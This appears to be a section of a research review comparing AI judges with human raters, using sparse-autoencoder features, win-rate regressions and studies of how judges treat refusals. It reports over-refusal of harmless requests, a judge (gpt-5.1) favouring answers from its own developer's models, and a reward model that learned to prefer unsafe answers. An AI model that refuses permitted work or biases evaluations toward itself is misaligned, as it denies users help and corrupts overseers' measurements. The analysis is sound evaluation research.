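Here $z_j$ is the feature's value and $x$ is the difference in word count between the answers, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $z_j$ rises by one standard deviation, the odds that A wins are multiplied by $e^{\beta_j}$. Longer answers often win and many traits come with extra length, so without the length term, the coefficient for a feature such as "gives a detailed explanation" would also include the effect of word count.

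Since odds are hard to interpret, the researchers also report the length-controlled win-rate difference, or Δ win-rate. They drop the pairs where the feature is zero and replace its value with an indicator $D_j$, which is 1 if answer A has more of the trait and 0 if answer B does. After refitting the regression with $D_j$, they compute the average over the remaining $n$ pairs:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sigma(\alpha + \beta_j + \gamma x_i) - \sigma(\alpha + \gamma x_i)\Big]$$

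For every pair, the regression predicts A's chance of winning twice, once as if A had the trait and once as if B had it, with the lengths unchanged. The Δ win-rate is the average difference between the two predictions.

Suppose that the fitted values are $\alpha = -0.405$, $\beta_j = 0.81$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and that there are only three pairs.

| Length of A compared with B | A's chance if B has the trait | A's chance if A has the trait | Difference |
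|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ($x = 0$) | 40.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| Much longer ($x = 2$) | 64.5% | 80.3% | 15.8 points |
| Much shorter ($x = -2$) | 19.7% | 35.5% | 15.8 points |

The Δ win-rate is the mean of the last column, about +17 points. The trait matters most when the lengths are equal, because in the other two pairs a big difference in length largely determines which response wins.

The Δ win-rate is the difference between an answer's win rate when it has the trait and its win rate when its rival has the trait. At equal length, a Δ win-rate of +20 points therefore means that the answer with the trait wins about 60% of the time, not 70%. On LMArena, Markdown formatting had a Δ win-rate of +19 points, so a formatted answer beat a plain one of the same length in roughly six comparisons out of ten.

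The formula controls for length but not for other features, so when two traits often occur together, each trait's score reflects the effect of both. In Community Alignment, "uses narrative prose, not lists" has a Δ win-rate of −48 points and "provides unstructured narrative prose without an outline or letter template" has one of −35. These effects overlap, so adding them would count the shared part twice. Wedgwood and colleagues' version of the formula also controls only for length, although they describe their measure as holding other features constant.

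Movva and colleagues report how often each feature is active, which a perturbation test can't show. The formatting feature was active in 45% of LMArena pairs. In the PRISM data, answering only "yes" had a larger effect, −32 points, but was active in just 3% of pairs.

An average effect can also hide disagreement among raters. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, so the researchers could estimate a separate coefficient for each person. The preference for lists over paragraphs varied more between people than any other preference. Annotators strongly favored lists overall, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

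### Traits a dataset can measure and traits raters reward

The SAE learns how the two answers in a pair differ without using the raters' choices, which are used only in the regression. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish measurable preferences, the traits that vary between the two answers, from expressed preferences, the traits that predict which answer raters choose. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, nobody can learn from the labels whether raters like formality.

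The preferences a dataset can measure depend largely on how its makers generated the answers. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and these answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with "diverse values", and these differ mostly in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. PRISM is therefore much more useful for studying how raters respond to evasive answers.

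Many measurable traits have no detectable effect on raters' preferences. On LMArena, only 7 of the 22 features with reliable descriptions significantly predicted the vote, but on Community Alignment, 29 of 31 did.

Whether a trait helps or hurts an answer also depends on who is choosing. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a model label 10,000 pairs from each for the same traits. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other trait in the comparison. A judge that is neutral about tone would therefore look too formal compared with LMArena voters and too casual compared with PRISM's participants.

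### How well the features explain human choices

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features capture real preferences by using them to predict the raters' choices. They measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Given a random pair that answer A won and a random pair that answer B won, the AUC is the probability that the prediction gives A a higher chance of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

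Averaged over five datasets, the SAE features reached 0.672. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data, which the researchers treat as the best achievable, reached 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That average covers wide variation:

| Dataset | SAE features | All 1,536 embedding numbers | Reward model | SAE's share of the reward model's gain |
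|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The features account for nearly all of the reward model's ability to predict LMArena votes, but for less than a third of it on HH-RLHF. As the middle column shows, most of the loss on HH-RLHF occurs before the SAE is applied. The AUC falls by 0.142 between the reward model and a simple classifier on the full embeddings, then by another 0.060 when the SAE reduces the embeddings to 32 features. The first drop is partly because the embeddings cover only the answers. Adding terms for how each answer relates to its prompt raised the classifier's AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, although the average difference across datasets was less than 0.01.

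A second test compared the SAE's features with the reasons some Community Alignment annotators had written for preferring an answer. The SAE had not used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether any of the four active features matched the annotator's explanation. At least one matched in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

The 27-point difference is good evidence that active features tend to concern what the annotator noticed, but weaker evidence about what the annotator liked, because the model was told to ignore direction. For example, the feature "does not discuss AI" counts as a match even if the annotator enjoyed the discussion of AI. The 33.3% also shows that some descriptions are broad enough to fit a third of explanations by chance.

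Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also rated descriptions of 47 features that predicted preferences. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. However, the researchers judged only the wording and did not check the descriptions against the pairs.

The features appear to be fairly stable. On HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different embedding model and with a different random starting point, then matched each feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run. Most of the published matches are close, such as "refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" and "refuses to provide harmful, offensive, or policy-violating content". The comparison is informal, because every feature has a nearest counterpart even when the two aren't similar.

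### Applying the method to judges

Wedgwood and colleagues replaced the human labels with their three judges' verdicts on the 27,734 pairs from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues had trained a separate SAE for each dataset to capture the particular ways its answers differ. Wedgwood and colleagues instead trained a single SAE on the pooled datasets, on the grounds that the same judge evaluates all of them. They then computed every feature's Δ win-rate for each judge and for the human raters, where a difference between the two indicates a judge-human gap.

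They also tested whether an SAE was the best tool for the job, by comparing five ways of producing 32 features:

- Plain PCA takes the main directions of variation in the embedding differences.
- The plain SAE follows the design of Movva and colleagues.
- The SAE with selection starts with 128 features, then uses a regression (the Lasso, which sets weak coefficients to zero) to keep the 32 that best predict a judge's verdict.
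- Supervised PCA first trains a small neural network to predict the verdict from the embeddings of the prompt and the answers, then applies PCA to the 32 numbers in the network's last hidden layer.
- The supervised SAE applies an SAE to that same layer.

They counted how many features received a description that passed a fidelity check and calculated how well all 32 features together predicted each judge.

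| Method | Describable features (of 32) | AUC, gpt-5.1 | AUC, claude-sonnet-4.5 | AUC, gemini-3-flash-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Plain SAE | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SAE with selection | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Where the table gives a range, the number of describable features depended on the judge. The plain SAE had more than four times as many describable features as plain PCA and predicted the verdicts almost as well, so Wedgwood and colleagues used it for the rest of their analysis.

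The SAE features miss more than half of the signal that the supervised features capture. For gpt-5.1, the AUC is 0.11 above chance with the SAE features and 0.31 above chance with the supervised features, so the SAE features carry about 35% of the supervised features' above-chance signal. The share is 44% for claude-sonnet-4.5 and 47% for gemini-3-flash-preview. These figures overstate how much the descriptions capture, because the AUC uses all 32 features and 14 of them have no description that passed.

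The features that Wedgwood and colleagues could interpret leave out most of what is predictable about gpt-5.1's choices. The judge may have strong preferences that don't appear in their results. The supervised features can't fill the gap, because almost none of them correspond to anything a model could describe.

Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the relation between embedding differences and verdicts is strongly nonlinear, and that a trait's effect therefore depends on what else is in the answers. They may be right, but the supervised network's advantage over the SAE could have other causes. The network received the prompt, which the SAE did not, and was trained on the verdicts, so it could have done better by checking whether an answer suits the question. The paper also doesn't state whether the network was trained on any of the pairs used to test the supervised features. If it was,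 the supervised scores are too high and the SAE's true share is larger than 35%.

Pooling the datasets may also have made the judges' choices harder to predict. Movva and colleagues predicted human choices on the same three sources with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.70, which is higher than the scores for judges, even though individual people are noisier than judges. The samples were not identical, but one likely reason for the gap is that 32 features had to cover three datasets at once.

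### Known and unknown concepts

Many researchers had grown sceptical of SAEs by 2025. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large evaluations in which simpler methods did as well or better. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues built 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's internal representations directly. In the other, Wu and colleagues found that prompting worked better than adjusting an SAE feature for making a model mention a given concept. After results like these, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority.

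Peng and colleagues argue that these failures all involve known concepts, which the researcher names at the start. An SAE is at a disadvantage there because its features summarize the original representation imperfectly, so a classifier that uses them has less information to work with. They think SAEs are better suited to finding unknown concepts, where the researcher has a question such as "what makes people click on a headline?" and no answer in mind. An unknown concept can still be a familiar idea. Everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not suspect that it predicts clicks. Refusals are a similar case for judges, because the idea is familiar but the main bias lists left it out.

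They argue, in part, that an SAE feature can be useful for discovery even if it makes errors. A feature that misses half the texts containing a concept is a poor detector, but it can still draw a researcher's attention to the concept. The researcher can then label the texts directly and test the concept without the SAE, and a mistaken lead will fail that test.

This argument comes from five researchers who had earlier built an SAE method together for generating hypotheses, so they were not neutral, and they acknowledge that other researchers report better results with known concepts too. But their reasoning holds up well for judges. It implies that SAEs are suited to finding new traits and bias lists to the next stage, because once an SAE has found a trait, it is a known concept and a direct test is the better tool.

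*BiasReducer* (2026) applies a similar network to the internal representations of a reward model. Training ties selected features to attributes chosen in advance, such as length, sycophancy and confidence. These features therefore don't have to be named afterwards, but the method can't discover an attribute that nobody had listed.

### Whether a description fits its feature

Wedgwood and colleagues calculated their Δ win-rates from the SAE's own values rather than relabelling the pairs directly, so the win-rates are accurate only if each description fits the pairs where its feature is active. Their evidence for that fit is weaker than in the original study. They had gpt-5.1 write each description from the five most extreme pairs and tested it on 100 others, all with strong activations, whereas Movva and colleagues drew their test pairs from all those with nonzero values.

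The difference matters because the Δ win-rate includes every pair where the feature is nonzero and uses only the sign, so a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. About four of the 32 features are active at a time, so a typical feature is active in one pair out of eight, or about 3,500 of the 27,734. If a feature responds to clear refusals at high values and to mere caution at low ones, its description will be "refusal" and will pass the test, but the Δ win-rate will mostly reflect caution.

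The fidelity scores in both studies also come entirely from language models. GPT-5 mini checked descriptions written by other OpenAI models, and in the second study the model that wrote the descriptions was also one of the judges being studied. If these models apply labels such as "empathy" or "harmful" in the same odd way, the check will match the description and nobody will notice the error. Having people label even 100 pairs per feature would address this problem at little cost.

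### Correlation and cause

A feature with a large Δ win-rate correlates with winning or losing but may not be the cause. Movva and colleagues report that in Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability have a Δ win-rate of −34 points. In one pair, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. One answer proposed a classic tuxedo, while the other began by saying that sustainability should come first, which was largely irrelevant to the request. Annotators probably disliked the irrelevance rather than the subject, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The feature reflects only the subject because the embeddings did not include the prompt, which is needed to tell whether an answer is relevant.

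Comparing a judge with people on the same pairs does not remove the problem. If a judge penalises irrelevant answers less than people do, it will choose the irrelevant answers about sustainability more often. In the analysis, this will look like a preference for sustainability. The judge and raters do choose differently on these pairs, but the difference comes from how they treat irrelevance, and it could disappear on prompts where sustainability is relevant.

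The identity of the model that wrote an answer can confound the analysis in the same way. gpt-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than human raters did. Any trait typical of those answers will look like something gpt-5.1 favors, even if gpt-5.1 is responding to another aspect of their style.

Movva and colleagues point out that a model trained on preference data can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. A reward model trained on Community Alignment may well give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability, even when the prompt is about climate change. The correlation is enough to predict what a model will learn, but researchers need to know the cause to explain or correct a judge's preference.

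Once an SAE has suggested which trait to change, a perturbation test can supply causal evidence. *UNMASK* (2026) describes such a procedure for text classifiers, which searches for misleading shortcuts and then tests whether a classifier relies on them. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference data, the search also found length, formatting and refusal language without being prompted to look for them. But that part of the study had no target model, so it did not include the causal test. Wedgwood and colleagues did not run one on their judges either.

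### Traits the method cannot find

Both SAE studies removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, partly because embeddings are a poor guide to correctness. Two answers that differ only in one wrong figure have nearly the same embedding. The results therefore don't show whether judges and people treat factual errors differently, and they may not apply to leaderboards with many maths or code questions. Both studies also kept only English prompts, so they miss preferences specific to other languages or cultures.

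A null result is also hard to interpret. *UNMASK* reports 95 candidate features, none of them significant, on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether answers follow precise instructions. Either surface traits have no bearing on which answer is better, or they matter in ways the method can't express. The search alone can't distinguish these explanations. The same uncertainty applies to the SAE. If no feature for flattery appears, flattery may not affect judges' choices, the answers may all be equally flattering, or the embedding may not capture it.

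The SAE is also likely to miss rare traits. It is trained to reconstruct embedding differences across the whole dataset, so using one of its 32 features for a trait that occurs in one pair out of 500 would reduce its error only slightly. Such a trait would still appear in about 55 pairs in the pooled data. Even if a judge and human raters disagreed on all of them, the SAE would probably have no feature for the trait, though a researcher who already suspected it could find the pattern by labelling the pairs.

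## Preference for refusals of sensitive requests

In an ethical refusal, a model declines a request on grounds of harm, law or morality ("I can't help with that because it may be harmful"). In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks an ability or some information, such as access to live news. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that two language-model judges were far more lenient than chatbot users towards ethical refusals, but no more lenient towards technical ones. Both judges still preferred an answer to a refusal most of the time.

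### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Pasch used the 49,938 single-question battles from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), including those that users declared a tie. The study excludes longer conversations because users sometimes try to talk a model out of refusing in them. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both released in 2024, judged the same battles and could also declare ties.

Pasch identified refusals with a classifier from an earlier study, which was trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers and was 88% accurate. It also recognises disclaimers, which are answers that include a reservation but still help. It labelled 2,655 of the 99,876 answers as ethical refusals and 3,202 as technical refusals. Some of these labels must be wrong, but the same labels apply to users and judges, so random errors would tend to shrink a difference between them rather than create one.

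| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: won / lost / tied | 8 / 51 / 41% | 31 / 50 / 19% | 27 / 58 / 15% |
| Ethical refusals: share of decided battles won | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals: won / lost / tied | 16 / 46 / 39% | 27 / 59 / 14% | 24 / 66 / 9% |
| Technical refusals: share of decided battles won | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Excluding ties, ethical refusals won 14% of the battles judged by users (8 / (8 + 51)), compared with 38% for GPT-4o and 32% for Llama. The judges' rates are between two and three times the users'. With ties included, the refusals' win rate was nearly four times as high with GPT-4o as with users, but this overstates the gap because users declared far more ties.

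The correction matters even more for technical refusals. Their raw win rates are also much higher with the judges than with users, but among decided battles their win rate with Llama is almost the same as with users, and with GPT-4o it is only five points higher.

Battles in which both models refused cause another problem. If a judge names a winner, one refusal wins and the other loses, even if the judge has no preference for refusals. A user may find both answers useless and call a tie. Judges that name more winners in these battles will therefore seem to favor refusals more.

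Pasch doesn't report how many battles had two refusals, but the table limits how much they could matter. Suppose all the users' ties on ethical refusals came from such battles, and the judges named a winner in every one. In the remaining battles, ethical refusals would win about 26% of GPT-4o's decisions and 15% of Llama's, compared with 14% of the users'. This is an extreme case, since users also tied on 31% of ordinary answers. Still, the table alone isn't enough to show that Llama was lenient.

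The study's regressions are better evidence because they take into account whether the opposing answer refused. They also control for length and for how similar each answer is to the prompt. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. It raised the chance of losing by 27, 6 and 16 points. With a tie counted as half a win, these estimates combine into one effect on the win rate:

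$$\text{effect} = \frac{\beta_{\text{win}} - \beta_{\text{loss}}}{2}$$

Here $\beta_{\text{win}}$ and $\beta_{\text{loss}}$ are the changes in the chances of winning and losing.

| Effect on win rate, ties as half a win | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −30 points | −9 points | −20 points |
| Technical refusal | −18 points | −19 points | −27 points |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalised technical refusals more. This reversal is the strongest evidence in the study, because a general difference between people and judges in harshness towards unhelpful answers could not produce it. Llama looks less lenient than GPT-4o only because it was harsher on both kinds of refusal. Relative to technical refusals, both judges treated ethical refusals about 20 points more leniently than users did.

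The effect on a leaderboard depends on how often models refuse. A model that gave ethical refusals to 10% of prompts would lose about 3 points of its overall win rate when users judge, but 0.9 when GPT-4o does. In the Arena data, fewer than 3% of answers were ethical refusals, so the average difference between the two win rates is only about half a point. It would be much larger on a benchmark made up of sensitive prompts.

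Disclaimers had smaller effects, lowering the chance of winning by 6 to 9 points with users, 5 to 6 with GPT-4o and 11 to 12 with Llama. So the judges weren't lenient toward every cautious answer.

### Direct comparisons of complying and refusing

Pasch's win rates combine cases where one answer refused with cases where both did, and Zhang and colleagues separated them. They used answer pairs that annotators had disagreed about in the MultiPref dataset, with prompts that Anthropic had collected for harmlessness research. When one answer complied and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. The rest were ties. Excluding ties, refusals won about 21% of the pairs.

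That is well below the 38% and 32% in the Arena data, perhaps partly because there were no pairs with two refusals. The prompts and answers also differed. The result shows that a judge can be lenient toward refusals by users' standards and still choose compliance by a wide margin. It doesn't show whether the judge was more lenient than the annotators, because they were divided on all of these pairs and the published figures don't give the split.

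The researchers found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark in which a judge scores answers to real users' requests. They identified the 50 most divisive prompts using a reward model trained to predict disagreement. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant answer every time. With only 21 cases, the true rate could be as low as about 87%.

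Zhang and colleagues therefore have the opposite concern to Pasch's. If a developer decides that a model should refuse whenever some people would consider an answer unsafe, that model would score lower on a benchmark like WildBench. They recommend removing such divisive prompts from tests of general ability.

When both answers refused, the judge cared a great deal about how they did it:

| What one refusal did and the other did not | Won | Lost | Tied |
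|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Suggested some other solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Criticised the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Stated plainly that it could not comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

A judge that prefers refusals containing moral criticism may be rewarding length rather than a display of good values. Refusals that criticise, advise or suggest alternatives are probably longer than a plain "I can't do that", and these comparisons don't control for length. The annotators had also disagreed about every pair, so the percentages may not apply to refusals in general.

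### Refusals and newer judges

Wedgwood and colleagues found signs of the same leniency in two of their three judges, which are more recent than Pasch's. One feature from their sparse autoencoder was described as fulfilling a "potentially sensitive request" instead of refusing. Its Δ win-rate (the trait's effect on the win rate, with length held fixed) was about four points lower for claude-sonnet-4.5 than for human raters, while the other two judges were closer to the raters. For another feature, described as fulfilling "inappropriate or harmful content requests" instead of refusing on safety or ethical grounds, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gpt-5.1 were both about six points below the raters.

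Claude was also the only judge with a negative Δ win-rate for answers that express a personal stance or identity without mentioning an AI's limits. So, unlike Pasch's judges, it may also favour some answers that resemble technical refusals.

These differences are small. When the answers are equally long, a six-point gap means that a refusal wins only about three more comparisons in 100 with the judge than with human raters. Chance may also have contributed. If a feature is active in about 3,500 pairs, which is typical for this dataset, a rough calculation gives the gap a standard error of about two points. A six-point gap would then be hard to explain by chance, but a four-point gap would be less convincing, because 18 describable features and three judges give 54 possible gaps, and one or two of them could be that large by chance.

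The two studies measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that judges have become less lenient since GPT-4o. Pasch counted answers that a classifier had labelled as refusals. An autoencoder feature can also be active when one answer is only a little more cautious than the other, which makes the measured effect smaller. Movva and colleagues found a feature for refusing in 16% of their LMArena pairs, but only 8.8% of the pairs contained an explicit refusal, so nearly half of the pairs where the feature was active had none.

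Wedgwood and colleagues also made their judges pick a winner, while Pasch allowed ties. They left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, which Pasch kept. Many of their human labels came from PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters may tolerate refusals better than Arena users do.

Refusals have also changed. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was 0 to 4%. Across all 16 models, 39% of refusals included useful alternative help. People and judges may react differently to these refusals than to the older ones. Running old and new judges on the same battles would show whether judges' leniency has really fallen.

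Wedgwood and colleagues also link refusals to gpt-5.1's 12-point preference for answers from OpenAI models. In about a quarter of the cases where gpt-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and the raters didn't, the feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active. They think this probably explains part of the preference.

For that to be true, the OpenAI answer would usually have to be the one that refused, and the paper doesn't make clear whether it was. Even then, refusals would explain very little of gpt-5.1's self-preference. If the feature was active in a quarter of all pairs with one OpenAI answer, and the OpenAI model refused in every one of them, a lean of three points toward refusals in those pairs would contribute only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points to the overall figure of 12.

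### Safety training as an explanation

Pasch suggests that judges reward ethical refusals because of their own safety training. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model trained this way may rate another model's refusal as good behaviour. Users may find the same refusal evasive or preachy.

The Arena results fit this explanation. If safety training is the cause, judges from different companies should be more lenient toward ethical refusals but not technical ones, and GPT-4o and Llama both show this pattern. But Pasch did not observe or change how any model was trained, and acknowledges that the study can't identify the cause. A direct test would have the same model judge the same battles before and after safety training.

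Another possible explanation is that ethical refusals contain more content that judges favor. A technical refusal often contains little beyond "I can't", while an ethical one can include an explanation of the danger and a safer alternative. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge strongly preferred refusals with suggestions to plain statements of inability. Pasch controlled for length but not for explanations or suggestions. The extra content would explain the gap only if judges favor it more than users do, which is plausible because a judge, unlike a user, has no use for the withheld answer.

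A refusal can also get a good score because it contains nothing objectionable. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examines tests for bias in models' answers. The two judges that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones rated refusals as unbiased. So if a model refuses more requests about one group than another, these judges make it look less biased against the first group. Refusals also scored as cleaner than ordinary answers when checked against a simple list of biased words. A word list has no safety training, so the effect doesn't require it. But these tests score single answers for bias, and judges asked to choose the more helpful of two answers may behave differently.

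Another possibility is that the gap arises mainly because Arena users vote on answers to their own questions, so a refusal denies them something they wanted. A model judge, like a paid annotator, evaluates answers to someone else's question, and people in that position might also be more forgiving of refusals. Researchers could test this by asking people who didn't write the questions to vote on the same Arena battles. If their votes matched the judges', safety training would not be needed to explain the gap.

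Safety training remains a reasonable explanation, particularly because the leniency applies only to ethical refusals. But it has not been distinguished from these alternatives in the Arena data, and more than one of these explanations could be true.

### Whether judges or users are right about refusals

Groups of human raters disagree about refusals, so a judge can't match them all. Movva and colleagues found that refusing had a Δ win-rate of −31 points among LMArena voters, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. The HH-RLHF raters, who judged some answers for harmlessness, preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests, and engaging with those requests instead of refusing had a Δ win-rate of −14 points.

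The disagreement arises partly because the datasets contain different requests, and disliking a refusal to discuss abortion is quite different from disliking a refusal to help with a crime. In PRISM, the Δ win-rate was +11 points for answers that gave substantive information about abortion and −14 points for answers that declined to give opinions on controversial topics.

On LMArena, many of the unpopular refusals appear to have been justified. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature, they found correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with unsafe answers that voters overwhelmingly chose. Answers without sexual roleplay or descriptions also did 14 points worse, and this held when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. So voters' dislike of refusals can't fully explain their preference for sexual content.

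The researchers then trained a reward model on these LMArena votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark whose safety section measures whether a reward model prefers safe answers. The model scored 8.9% on that section, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. When they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the model again, its safety score rose to 46.2%, without a detectable loss on the rest of the benchmark.

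The same relabelling substantially changed the Arena ranking. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size would raise a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 66%.

This is good evidence that agreement with Arena voters is a poor standard for judging answers to harmful requests. It doesn't prove that all 1,000 votes were mistaken, because RewardBench 2 has its own standard of safety and the researchers relabelled the pairs by feature value without deciding whether each refusal was right.

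Judges can still be wrong when they reward a refusal of a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with the prompt "How to kill a python process". The prompt is about stopping a computer program, but a model may refuse because of the word "kill". The paper also notes that training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make it refuse more harmless ones. If safety training has the same effect on a judge, the judge could accept another model's over-refusals.

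Some tests separate needless refusals from warranted ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous. Its judges came from two model families, in case judges trained to similar safety standards made the same errors. But these judges only classified the answers, so to learn whether a judge's leniency is an error, researchers would need judges and people to choose between a compliant answer and a refusal for both safe and unsafe prompts.

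The features from Wedgwood and colleagues suggest what such a study might find. gpt-5.1 differed from human raters on harmful requests but was close to them on sensitive ones, while claude-sonnet-4.5 differed on both. gpt-5.1 may therefore be lenient toward refusals mainly when they are warranted, while Claude may be lenient more generally. This evidence is weak because the features describe differences between answers and don't establish whether a request was harmful.

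Human preferences may not provide the missing standard either. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 participants questions with either a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book or to use offensively. Participants preferred full answers in both cases, and the motive had almost no effect on their ratings, so these ratings can't show when a model ought to refuse. The participants were role-playing, though, and people who really had these motives might respond differently.

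In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were more satisfied with made-up answers than with honest refusals. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but users were still slightly less satisfied on average than with a chatbot that never refused. A judge that preferred the honest refusal would be right to disagree with these users.

Developers can also reduce the conflict by changing how a model refuses. Zheng, Hu and colleagues found that partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out details someone could act on, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The six reward models they tested undervalued such answers. When general information is safe to give, a reward model could therefore match users' preferences more closely without rewarding harmful answers.

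Developers can also tell a judge which refusals to penalise. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5-mini helps train a model not to refuse harmless prompts. One of its instructions is to rate responses from 1, for a direct answer, to 5, for a refusal that lectures the user or blocks even safe related requests. On these prompts, the final reward averages the scores from GPT-5-mini and a reward model for helpfulness. The method requires knowing beforehand which prompts are harmless, information that a judge in an ordinary Arena comparison doesn't have.

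## Empathy, emotion and concreteness

Wedgwood and colleagues also found that judges and human raters differ on ordinary requests, such as those for advice about a new situation. The claim that judges favour concreteness and empathy is based on two features from their sparse autoencoder. Judges favoured concreteness, whereas human raters disfavoured it. Both groups favoured empathy, but judges did so more strongly.

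### The two features

The first feature, described as "focuses on concrete structures, traditions, and measurable processes rather than flexibility or embracing uncertainty", had a positive Δ win-rate for all three judges and a negative one for human raters.

The second feature describes answers that frame a situation in terms of "personal growth, challenge, and resilience" rather than "emotions, empathy, or spirituality". Its Δ win-rate was negative for both people and judges, which means both tended to choose the answer about emotions. The human figure was at least seven points higher than the judges', so people's preference was weaker. For example, if the figure were −4 for people and −11 for a judge, the answer about emotions would win 52% of the time with people and 55.5% with the judge when both answers were the same length.

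In their introduction, Wedgwood and colleagues write that humans tend to value personal growth while judges prefer empathy and emotions. This overstates the finding on personal growth, because the human raters also chose against it on average.

The gap is probably not due to chance. By the rough calculation used above for refusals, a typical gap has a standard error of about two points, so a seven-point gap is more than three standard errors. All three judges show the gap, but this adds less support than three independent results would, because each gap is measured from the same human figure and the judges mostly agree with one another.

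### What the labels combine

Neither feature isolates a single trait. Emotions, empathy and spirituality are different things, and an answer can recommend prayer without any warmth. "Empathy" is also ambiguous, because an answer that tells a manager to show staff more empathy is about empathy but may not be empathetic towards the manager.

Movva and colleagues found separate features for some of these traits in Community Alignment, one of the three datasets that Wedgwood and colleagues pooled. The Movva results cover only human annotators.

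| Trait of the answer | Δ win-rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, practical suggestions, without ethical or philosophical reframing | +36 | 24% |
| Actionable steps over abstract mindset advice | +17 | 15% |
| Traditional, cautious choices that respect authority | +17 | 20% |
| Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 | 10% |
| Emphasis on growth, resilience and community support | −7 | 11% |
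| Cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details | −25 | 27% |

The annotators were only slightly less likely to choose an answer that focused on emotions and empathy, but much less likely to choose one with cultural or spiritual reflections. The judges' stronger preference for "emotions, empathy, or spirituality" could therefore mean that they penalise spiritual content less than people do, even if they don't favour empathy any more.

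The annotators also disagreed far more about spiritual reflections than about empathy. Their preferences on these reflections varied with their politics and education, while a focus on emotions and empathy was among the five traits on which individual annotators differed least. If spirituality causes the gap, its size will depend heavily on who the human raters are.

The concreteness feature has the same problem. Community Alignment annotators favoured traditional, cautious choices by 17 points, but they also favoured, by 6 points, answers that did not emphasise tradition, history or cultural heritage. They seem to have liked conventional advice more than discussion of traditions, and "traditions" in Wedgwood and colleagues' label could refer to either.

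### Actionable advice and the concreteness feature

People prefer actionable steps to abstract advice about mindset, but they have a negative Δ win-rate on the concreteness feature, which contrasts fixed structures and measurable processes with flexibility. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two features compare concreteness with different alternatives.

Suppose someone asks how to get fitter and receives one of these answers:

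- "Walk for twenty minutes after dinner, or cycle if you prefer" is actionable and flexible.
- "Follow the official programme and log your heart rate every week" is actionable, structured and measurable.
- "Think of fitness as a journey with no fixed destination" is abstract and open-ended.

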